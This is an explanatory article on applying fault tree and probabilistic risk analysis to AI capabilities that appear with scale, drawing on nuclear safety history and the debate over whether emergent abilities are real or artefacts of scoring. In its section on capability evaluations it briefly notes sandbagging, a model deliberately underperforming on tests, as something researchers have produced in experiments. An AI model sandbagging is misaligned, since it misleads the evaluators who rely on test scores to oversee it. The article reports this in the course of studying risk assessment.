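# Can fault-tree style risk analysis handle AI capabilities that appear only with scale?

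## What are fault trees, hazards and emergent capabilities?

Fault tree analysis is a safety engineering method in which an analyst picks one event that must not happen, such as an airliner crash, and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The method and its relatives developed in the nuclear and aerospace industries in the mid-twentieth century, and researchers now want to apply them to large AI models. The first step is difficult because a fault tree depends on a list of what can go wrong, and a larger model may be able to do something that its predecessors could not do and that nobody had listed.

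Engineers knew long before AI that the list was a weak point. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says in its glossary entry *Fault tree* that a fault tree identifies "all of the pathways" to a system failure. But in *Fault Tree Handbook*, which the NRC also published, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) warn that a fault tree is "not a model of all possible system failures". It covers only the faults that bear on the chosen event, and among those only the ones that the analyst finds most credible. The gap between "all" and "most credible" may be small for a reactor's protective systems, which engineers understand very well. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the gap is not small for general-purpose AI, because nobody can define the limits of what such a system might do.

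### Hazard, likelihood, severity and risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), which takes its vocabulary from international standards, gives high voltage and disease-causing organisms as examples. Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs. Risk managers, unlike statisticians, use the word interchangeably with "probability". Severity is how bad the harm would be, and risk is the combination of likelihood and severity.

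The use of "hazard" is less settled than these definitions suggest. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) uses the word for the outcome that analysts want to prevent, such as damage to the fuel in a reactor core. In *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, uses it for a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around the system are bad enough. Two aircraft flying too close together are a hazard in Leveson's sense, even though nothing on either aircraft has broken. Her definition is part of STPA, a method for finding hazards that can arise without anything breaking.

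The NRC splits risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what follows if it happens. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, take the same triplet from a 1981 paper by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick. In symbols, the risk of a system is a set

R = {⟨s₁, p₁, x₁⟩, ⟨s₂, p₂, x₂⟩, …}

in which each s is a scenario, p its probability and x its consequence. The notation makes the trouble with a missing entry easy to see. Suppose an analyst lists ten scenarios and arrives at a total chance of disaster of one in 100,000 per year. The total stays at one in 100,000 whether or not an eleventh scenario exists in the world, because only listed scenarios enter the sum.

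Touzet and colleagues and Jackson and colleagues both class an AI capability as a source of risk, and object to treating it as the risk itself. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software. That figure measures the agent's ability. The chance of a damaging attack also depends on who has the agent, what they aim it at and how well the target's owners have defended it. Defenders can use the same agent to find and patch vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them.

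### What the four methods are for

Analysts use a fault tree to find the causes of one chosen event by linking faults through logic gates. The event can be as serious as the loss of a submerged submarine or as minor as a car that does not start. Nuclear, aerospace and chemical engineers use the method.

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. It combines fault trees with event trees, which are diagrams that trace what follows from one starting event, such as a broken cooling pipe, as each safeguard works or fails. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to combine them on a large scale, and the NRC still relies on PRA in regulating power plants. The uncertainty is fairly small in PRA estimates of how often a reactor core might be damaged, but much larger in estimates of the resulting illness and economic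 loss, which depend on factors such as the wind.

Analysts use fault trees to find failed parts and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find inadequate control. In STPA, they ask how an operator, a computer or a whole organisation could issue the wrong command, or the right one too late, while every component works as designed. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) credits the method to Leveson and her colleague John Thomas and describes its spread from aerospace to other industries.

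A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, meant to persuade somebody, usually a regulator or a company's own management, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms in Britain write them, and some AI developers now refer to them in their safety policies. Touzet and colleagues caution that a safety case does not itself list every scenario or estimate probabilities; a risk model can supply both.

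### How developers make a large language model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the network and has it repeatedly predict the next word or piece of a word. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

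In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training algorithm rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check that the answer is right. The developer then connects the model to other software, such as a web browser, a memory store or a program that runs code. A model that can plan and act through such tools with little supervision is an agent.

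A pump in a reactor has a function because a designer gave it one, and an analyst can go down the parts list asking how each function might fail. Developers of AI models have no comparable blueprint, as Touzet and colleagues point out, because a model's internal structure comes from fitting its parameters to data. No engineer writes down the abilities the model is meant to have, and a list of its parameters is of little help in working out what the whole model will do.

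"Scale" means something different at each stage. In pretraining, it covers the number of parameters, the quantity of data and the amount of computation, which researchers count in arithmetic operations. These tend to grow together, but the model Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher and used similar training compute. In reinforcement learning, scale is the computation used for practice and feedback. When somebody uses the finished model, it is the computation used to produce the answer (inference scale), and a model that can work through more intermediate steps before replying can solve harder problems. Bengio and colleagues write that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from the training that follows pretraining and from computation at the time of use, and less from size alone.

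A model can therefore gain an ability after training, without any change to its parameters. Safety engineers have faced a similar problem. Vesely and colleagues treat a four-engine aircraft that has lost an engine as a new system, with different landing characteristics. Losing two engines can produce any of six new systems, depending on which two fail. By the same reasoning, a model with a new tool or a larger budget for thinking is a new system and needs a new analysis.

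### What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do. It is often a benchmark, which combines a scoring rule with a fixed set of tasks, such as three-digit sums or law exam questions.

A model's score depends on the test conditions as well as the model. Elicitation is the effort to make a model show the most it can do, through better prompts, tools or further training. One technique is to prompt the model to write out its intermediate steps before answering. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that on mathematical word problems this beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with roughly 10²³ operations or more. An evaluator who had tried the technique on smaller models could reasonably have dropped it, and would then have underestimated the larger ones.

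A low evaluation score is ambiguous. The model may lack the ability, the elicitation may have been poor, or the model may have performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging and have produced in experiments. High scores can also mislead, since a model sometimes finds a shortcut through a multiple-choice test. Evaluations also cover only the tasks that someone has thought to write.

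### Three senses of "emergent"

Wei and colleagues, most of them then at Google, gave the definition that most later work adopts or disputes. They call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They conclude that nobody could have predicted such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. They trace the idea to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson on how a change in quantity can become a change in kind.

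The standard graph of an emergent capability plots performance against training compute. On a set of arithmetic problems, the performance of GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models, stays close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then climbs at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA starts to climb at about 10²³ on the same problems, so the threshold cannot be a fixed property of the ability. Wei and colleagues also make this point, noting that better training data, for instance, might lower the threshold. Researchers still dispute how abrupt the climb is, and the answer depends partly on how the problems are scored.

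Whether an ability counts as emergent under this definition also depends on which models have been trained. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) observes that a laboratory that built only very large models would see nothing emerge, because its models would already have the abilities. Other definitions do not refer to size. Some writers call an ability emergent if the developer did not explicitly train for it; Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that arise unexpectedly and are hard to predict even with full information about the training. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think that most of this usage has little to do with emergence as scientists use the word. They call a property emergent, even without a sudden change, when it permits a simpler description that still predicts the system's behaviour, as the equations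 of fluid flow do for large numbers of molecules.

Safety engineers use "emergent" in their own sense, for hazards that arise from the interaction of parts. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter on the design of complex systems, treats safety as a property of the whole that one cannot find by inspecting components. Vesely and colleagues give an example from the American Civil War. General Beauregard sent an officer a message, then an amended one, then a third, each by a different rider. Nobody in the chain failed at his task, but the riders arrived in the wrong order, and the battle went worse as a result.

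"Emergent" also describes behaviour that arises among many agents. Birds that avoid crowding their neighbours, match their direction and stay close to the group will steer around an obstacle together, though no bird directs the flock. Insects that leave chemical traces for one another exploit food efficiently as a colony. Groups of AI agents that adapt to each other could likewise settle into patterns, cooperative or otherwise, that testing a single agent would not reveal.

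Neither of these kinds of emergence requires a larger model. A third rider or a second agent may be enough, and an engineer can look for the effect by studying how the parts are connected. An emergent capability in Wei and colleagues' sense, by contrast, is a change in what one component can do. Replacing a model with its larger successor could therefore change a system's hazards even if every connection stayed the same.

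### Sudden, predictable, looked for

Discussions of emergent capabilities tend to conflate three questions: whether an ability appears suddenly, whether anyone could have predicted it, and whether anyone thought to look for it. Answering one doesn't settle the others. Water changes abruptly when it boils, but its boiling point is well known. A share price may rise gradually even though no one could have predicted the rise.

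Researchers can test for an ability and still misjudge why a model lacks it. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the problem, and suggested building a model of a different design. Google then scaled up its PaLM model to 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, without any such redesign, and it beat chance.

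The opposite case is less well documented. Wei and colleagues concede that researchers probably do not know the full range of tasks that language models can perform. An ability might improve smoothly through five generations of models and still surprise everyone if nobody tests for it until the fifth. Researchers would then have only one result, so they could not tell whether the rise was sudden.

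The three questions have different consequences for a fault tree. A sudden gain makes an existing probability go out of date quickly, perhaps between one model and the next. If the gain is also unpredictable, the analyst has no sound number to enter before training, but can still enter the event, because the notation includes a diamond for events left undeveloped for lack of information. An ability that nobody thought to look for is missing from the tree entirely, even if it grew smoothly. Published taxonomies of AI risk can narrow this gap by reminding analysts of things they would have missed. However, Ziosi and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett, warn that a long list can look complete when there are no data to show that it is.

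## How does a fault tree produce a probability?

An engineer can use a fault tree to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. When the US government tried in the 1970s to estimate how often a commercial power reactor would melt its core, there were no such meltdowns to count. But pumps, valves and power supplies break fairly often, and their operators keep records. A fault tree uses logic to link these failures to a meltdown, and simple arithmetic to estimate the meltdown's probability from the records.

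### Gates and cut sets

The analyst starts from the top event, the outcome to avoid, and works out what would immediately cause it. Suppose two electric pumps supply a plant's cooling water and either pump is enough. The top event, "no cooling when the plant needs it", happens if the power supply fails or if both pumps fail. The analyst therefore draws an OR gate under the top event, with "power fails" and an AND gate as its inputs. The AND gate joins "pump A fails" and "pump B fails". An OR gate's output occurs if at least one input occurs, and an AND gate's output occurs only if all its inputs do.

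These three faults are basic events, which means the analyst gives each one a probability and does not break it down further. The analyst could go on to the pump's bearings and then to the steel in them, but Vesely and colleagues advise analysts who want a probability to stop at components for which they can get failure data.

The diagram translates directly into algebra, with "+" for OR and "·" for AND. If T is the top event, P the power failure, and A and B the pump failures, then

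T = P + A·B

Each term on the right is a minimal cut set, a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. Even without numbers, the formula shows that a power supply failure alone can disable the whole system. Real trees are much bigger. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) mentions trees with more than a million minimal cut sets. Software usually drops the least likely ones, such as those with a probability below 10⁻¹².

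Now suppose that when the plant needs cooling, the power supply fails 1 time in 1,000 and each pump fails 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The probability of the top event is then

0.001 + 0.0001 − (0.001 × 0.0001) = 0.0010999

The subtraction corrects for double-counting cases in which the power and both pumps fail. It makes so little difference that analysts usually skip it and add up the cut sets' probabilities, which gives 0.0011. This shortcut, called the rare-event approximation, can only overestimate the probability, and Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend a more exact formula once the sum exceeds about 0.1.

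Engineers can also use the sum to decide where to spend money. Power failure accounts for about 91% of the total here, so a perfect power supply would cut the risk to 0.0001, whereas perfect pumps would cut it only to 0.001. Stamatelatos and colleagues report a similar imbalance in many past analyses, where fewer than a fifth of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the probability.

### When both pumps fail for the same reason

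Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is correct only if one pump's failure doesn't make the other more likely to fail. Two pumps of the same make may share a manufacturing flaw, or the same technician may have misaligned both. When a shared cause like this makes both pumps fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of check valves that somebody installed backwards and nobody tested afterwards, so the mistake went undetected.

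The usual way to allow for it is a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that also strike its twins. Suppose that a tenth of pump failures are shared. The shared failure, C, has probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, which leaves 0.009 for each pump's separate failures. Since C can disable either pump, the analyst puts it beside both:

T = P + (A + C)·(B + C) = P + C + A·B

Multiplying out the brackets also produces A·C and B·C, but these are not minimal, because C is enough by itself. The total is 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0021.

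The risk from the pumps has gone up elevenfold, and the total has nearly doubled. Adding a third identical pump would hardly help. If the pumps were independent, all three would fail together only one time in a million, but C would disable the third pump along with the others. The value of redundancy therefore depends heavily on the beta factor, which is harder to measure than the failure rate of one pump because joint failures are rare. An analyst who can name a shared cause, such as the power supply, draws it in the tree as a separate event. The beta factor covers the remaining shared causes, including any the analyst doesn't know about.

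### Where the numbers come from

Stamatelatos and colleagues rank the sources of evidence about a component from best to worst: its own record in the same service, the record of a similar design, laboratory life tests, the supplier's data, and general reliability handbooks. To turn a record into a probability, analysts normally assume a constant failure rate λ, meaning the component is past its early defects and has not started to wear out. The probability that it fails within a time t is then 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt when λt is small.

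Standby equipment needs a different calculation because it can break without anyone noticing. Suppose a standby pump breaks once in 50 months on average and technicians test it every month. A break goes unnoticed for half a month on average, so the pump is out of order 1% of the time, which matches the probability of 0.01 in the example.

Safety engineers usually have years or decades of data, as a former ExxonMobil engineer points out in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*. For some parts, however, they have none. Stamatelatos and colleagues reproduce a data sheet from the space shuttle's risk assessment with an entry for leaks from a burst disc, a seal designed to give way under pressure. The entry lists no failures and no hours of exposure, but it still gives a failure rate of 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The shuttle's analysts assembled such rates from historical data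 and expert judgement. They gave this one an error factor of 15, meaning that they were 90% confident that the true rate lay between one-fifteenth of their median estimate and 15 times that estimate, a 225-fold range.

Expert judgement also supplies many of the probabilities for human error. Analysts can usually estimate how often an operator will omit a required step. They generally leave out errors of commission, which are inappropriate actions that make matters worse, because they cannot list everything an operator might do.

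Analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to carry uncertainty through the tree. A computer draws a value for each basic event from its range of plausible values, calculates the probability of the top event, and repeats this 10,000 times or more. The spread of the results represents the uncertainty in the top event's probability. If the estimates for both pumps come from the same data, an error in the data affects both, so the computer has to use the same draw for each. Suppose each pump's failure probability has a mean of 0.01 and follows the lognormal distribution that analysts generally use, with an error factor of 10. The average chance of both pumps failing is then about 0.0007 with a shared draw, compared with 0.0001 with separate draws, even if the pumps have no physical connection.

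### From failure to consequence

The fault tree has given the probability that one safeguard fails. An event tree puts this number into the story of an accident. Suppose that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Cooling then works or fails, and if it fails, the containment building either holds or leaks. With 0.0021 for the cooling and, say, 0.1 for the containment, the worst branch has a frequency of

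0.001 × 0.0021 × 0.1 = 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per year

or about once in five million years.

Each probability in the tree has to account for what has already gone wrong. Suppose the containment always leaks without its fans, and the fans run on the same power supply as the pumps. A power failure then leads to a leak, and the frequency of the worst branch rises to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per year, five times the earlier figure, even though no component has become less reliable.

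Further models estimate how much radioactive material escapes, where the wind takes it and how many people it harms. The analyst then has all three parts of the risk triplet: scenario, probability and consequence. Kaplan and Garrick introduced the triplet in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They object to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it treats a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever the products match. They prefer a curve that shows the frequency of accidents at or above each level of damage. Since nobody knows these frequencies exactly, they use a family of curves, one for each degree of confidence.

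### The Reactor Safety Study

Rausand (2005) traces fault tree analysis to Bell Telephone Laboratories, which first used it in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. Early in the Apollo programme, NASA calculated the probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back. The result was so low that the agency gave up on quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

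Nuclear regulators went ahead with the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report, despite doubts. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes Stephen Hanauer, a government safety official, wondering beforehand, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study's reception was so hostile that in 1977 the NRC set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis.

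Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, but they criticized how the study had applied it. They could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that it had understated the uncertainty. The study team claimed accuracy to within a factor of 5, which the reviewers thought too small, though they did not offer a figure of their own.

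Lewis and colleagues' most damaging example was a common-cause calculation. The study team wanted the probability that three adjacent control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If the rods were independent, all three would fail with probability 10⁻¹². If 1% of single failures also disabled the other two rods, the probability would be 10⁻⁶. The team had little basis for choosing between these, so it took the geometric mean, 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They would have preferred upper and lower bounds to a single number.

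The damage to the final results may have been smaller than this suggests. NRC staff used operating experience to estimate how often an entire shutdown system would fail, and the reviewers calculated that this estimate was four to five times higher than the study's figure. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, a defence of the study, concluded that the study's average risk was probably 12 times too high and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981) cites an industry report that disputed only the word "greatly" in the reviewers' finding that the study had greatly understated its error bounds. So the main argument was about how much uncertainty the study had left out.

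The NRC accepted the review and, in a statement quoted by the campaign group WISE, said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. In a short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the NRC credits the accident with rescuing the method, because the study had foreseen that small coolant leaks and operator error would be important. Lewis and colleagues had complained the year before the accident that NRC policy did not adequately reflect these findings. The study was better at identifying which accidents to worry about than at estimating how often they would happen.

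### The scenarios that nobody listed

Besides the uncertainty in the listed probabilities, there was the problem of omissions. Lewis and colleagues thought it "conceptually impossible" for a fault tree or event tree to be complete in a mathematical sense. An analyst could at best show, with reasonable assurance, that the omissions were small, and they were not persuaded that the study had shown this for fires, earthquakes or accidents started by human error. One of the reviewers, Frank von Hippel, went further and doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone had shown.

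Kaplan and Garrick accept that every list of scenarios is incomplete. They reply that the same is true of any analysis of the alternatives to nuclear power, so incompleteness alone is no reason to reject reactors. This argument holds only if the alternatives are about as unfamiliar as reactors. They also suggest, more practically, that analysts add a final category called "other" and estimate its probability as they would for any listed scenario. Analysts always have some evidence for this estimate, because they know that no unlisted scenario has happened yet, or they would have listed it. The "other" category is still in use, and TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* teaches it to engineering students.

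A longer operating record puts a tighter limit on the probability of the "other" category, which covers scenarios the fault tree doesn't list. Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors. If an event has not happened in that time, one can say with 95% confidence only that it happens less than about once in 100 reactor-years. The "other" category could therefore still be much more probable than all the listed scenarios combined. A new kind of machine has no operating record from which to estimate the category's probability.

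### Why software is hard to fit in

Analysts can enter a software error in a fault tree as a basic event, but its probability is hard to find. Two pumps of the same design usually wear out at different times, but programs do not wear out. Their faults are design errors, which are present in every copy from the first day and have no effect until a particular input triggers them.

A failure rate can still be meaningful because nobody knows when the triggering input will arrive, as Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). The rate applies to a program in a particular pattern of use, so it can change when people use the program differently, even if the code stays the same.

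Very low failure rates are also practically impossible to measure. A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which would take a single computer about 114,000 years to run. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA analyzed the statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and concluded that the required testing was infeasible. Littlewood and Strigini offer a rule of thumb that, without other strong evidence, a program that has run for some period without failing has only about an even chance of doing so again for the same period. Less demanding targets are feasible to test, since ten thousand hours is a little over a year.

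Redundancy doesn't solve this either, because two copies of a program contain the same faults and will fail on the same input, which means a beta factor of 1. Separate teams can write different versions, but Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could establish that the versions fail independently at such low failure rates.

### What the calculation assumes

The pump calculation depends on five assumptions, as do the much larger calculations for reactors. All five become harder to defend when one component is an AI model that may gain new abilities.

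1. The list of causes is complete, or whatever is missing is small.

2. The probabilities are stable. A failure rate measured over the past few years has to hold for the whole period that the analysis covers.

3. The analyst knows which events depend on one another, and how strongly. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect this.

4. The system stays the same. Even a repair that the analysis itself prompts will make the analysis out of date. The Reactor Safety Study found that a check valve problem was the largest contributor to meltdown risk in one type of reactor, and by 1978 operators had already dealt with it.

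5. The data come from comparable systems. The Reactor Safety Study examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. Many of these lacked an automatic pump trip that, in one of the two, had cut the calculated probability of a meltdown after a failed shutdown by a factor of 10.

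## Do capabilities really appear suddenly as models grow?

Capabilities do appear suddenly on the graphs that made emergent capabilities famous. Since 2023, researchers have argued about whether these jumps reflect changes in the models or only in how the tests are scored. Scoring explains many of the jumps but not all of them, since later experiments, mostly on small models, found abrupt changes that remain when the scoring changes. Risk assessors also have a separate reason to take the jumps seriously, because the scores that produce most of them often correspond to harm.

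### The graphs of 2022

Wei and colleagues drew their graphs from results for five families of language models. One of their examples was MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models answer truthfully, only the largest Gopher model, trained with 5 × 10²³ operations, scored clearly above chance. GPT-3 began to solve four- and five-digit additions and subtractions only when trained with 3.1 × 10²³ operations, about 13 times as many as for three-digit ones.

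Wei and colleagues saw a possible flaw in these graphs. A test that accepts only an exactly correct answer gives a model no credit for getting more of the digits right. They looked again at six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Even among small models that scored at chance, the larger ones gave higher probabilities to the correct answers. But Wei and colleagues thought this was at best part of the explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly right. The rising probabilities also didn't show at what size the scores would jump.

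### The mirage argument

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this caveat into a general explanation. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a digit or part of a word. Suppose that a model with N parameters gets each token right with probability

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. This probability climbs smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. If an answer has L tokens, all of them have to be right and the errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p(N)^L, which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. The expected number of wrong tokens, L × (1 − p(N)), falls without any such break.

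Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether capabilities appear suddenly by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted only exact matches as correct, the ability appeared suddenly for answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer, the improvement was gradual. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance, which the original tests had been too short to detect.

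For other models, the researchers had only published results. Of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed on BIG-Bench, more than 92% appeared under two of the benchmark's 39 preferred scores. These were exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives a point if the model's top-ranked option is correct and nothing otherwise. The figure is weaker evidence that the choice of score causes the jumps if these two scores are also the most widely used on BIG-Bench. But the researchers also produced jumps deliberately. They trained simple networks to reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images reconstructed to within a fixed error, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

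In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) doubt that the arithmetic results settle the question. They point out that a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has made a one-token error but is off by 7,000, so it is unclear whether edit distance measures skill at arithmetic. They also cite a sharp improvement in French-to-English translation under BLEU, a score that gives partial credit. This is weak evidence, because Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU can drop sharply when the error rate rises slightly. The mirage paper claims only that some claimed emergent abilities are probably artefacts, and explicitly leaves open whether others are real.

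### Twenty steps in a row

The effect is easy to reproduce by hand for a task with 20 steps that must all be right, assuming the errors are independent.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all 20 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

From the top row to the bottom row, the number of correct steps rises by about a quarter, while the chance of finishing the task rises about 70-fold. A model with an accuracy of 0.70 per step would finish about one task in 1,250. It would score zero on a 200-question test 85% of the time, and the evaluator might well conclude that it lacked the ability.

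Early results on three-digit addition roughly fit this pattern. According to figures from Ganguli and colleagues, quoted by Berti and colleagues, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, the accuracy per digit would be about 22%, 43% and 93%. For each doubling in size, the score on whole sums rose three times as fast between the second and third models as between the first and second, while the accuracy per digit rose a little more slowly than it had between the first two.

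Real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and had them keep a running total as new words came in. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but by the fifteenth turn even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. Accuracy fell as the task went on. It fell further when the researchers planted errors in a model's earlier answers, except in models that reasoned before answering. The table therefore shows the shape of the effect, but an evaluator shouldn't use it to forecast how a particular model will do.

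### What remains when the scoring changes

A multiple-choice answer is a single step, so errors don't compound as they do over a long chain of steps. For these questions, Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct answer, so lower is better. With this score, the jumps in the LaMDA models' performance disappeared.

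Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) object in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a better Brier score does not always mean a better model. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A averages 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75. The second has half the error, though neither has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues believe that only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing, but this depends on their assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores.

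Du and colleagues compared models by pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token, instead of by size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same kind of data and gave them 12 tests. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, and two sets of school mathematics problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, whatever the model's size, and then began to rise. For the two exams, they also measured the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer, and both began to improve at the same loss.

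Scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, which is evidence against a sudden jump. That threshold applies only to models that are trained on the same data and divide text into tokens the same way. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) similarly reports that most toy models passed a given transition at about the same loss, regardless of size. However, Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had matching losses but very different abilities after a shift in the data.

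An overall score can also stay flat because results on easy and hard questions move in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its questions into ten groups by difficulty. As models grew, results on the hardest questions got worse and then better, while results on the easiest got better, then worse, then better again. The two trends roughly cancelled out until results on the easy questions began their final rise, and at about that point the overall score began to rise sharply. Under a continuous score, the rise remained sharp on MMLU and an arithmetic test but became smooth on a test of Persian. Wu and Lo judged difficulty by how smaller models had done, so some of the contrast between the groups may come from the sorting.

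One of the hard questions is about where heat "doesn't flow" under the second law of thermodynamics. Small models assigned a probability of only 18% to the correct answer, from cold to hot without external energy, and 29% to the answer that would be right without the word "doesn't". A somewhat better model may choose that wrong answer more often than a poor one, because it has learned enough physics to know where heat flows but still overlooks the "doesn't".

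### The same model, trained again

Most of these graphs show one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

At many model sizes, the training runs split into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. A researcher who trains a single model at each size sees a jump when one model comes from the failing cluster and the next from the successful one. The same experiment can produce a smooth line with other random seeds. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of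 error.

There was still a size below which no run succeeded. Successful runs appeared abruptly above it, well before models were large enough for most runs to succeed. The typical result at a given size can therefore be a poor guide to what is possible at that size.

Training a large model repeatedly is too expensive, so for a more realistic test the researchers erased the last layers of a Qwen model with 500 million parameters and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs scored close to zero on MMLU and others scored 25% or more. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reliably reached the higher level. A score of zero is worse than guessing and means that the model didn't produce a valid answer. The low-scoring runs had failed to learn the format of the exam, which is a much smaller failure than not learning its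 subjects.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found the same kind of luck in Pythia, a family of small open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used ten training runs at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. The probability of the right number stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The jump came when the model learned which earlier parts of the text to draw on, known as its "attention patterns". When the researchers transplanted these patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, it gained most of the ability.

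These jumps occur during the training of one model, so they do not show that capabilities would also jump between finished models of increasing size. Berti and colleagues report that Gu and colleagues did find a sharp transition with size. Their models learned invented biographies mixed into a large body of web text, and the transition appeared in the loss, which is a continuous measure. It also depended on the mixture. Below a certain proportion of biographies, a model memorised almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times.

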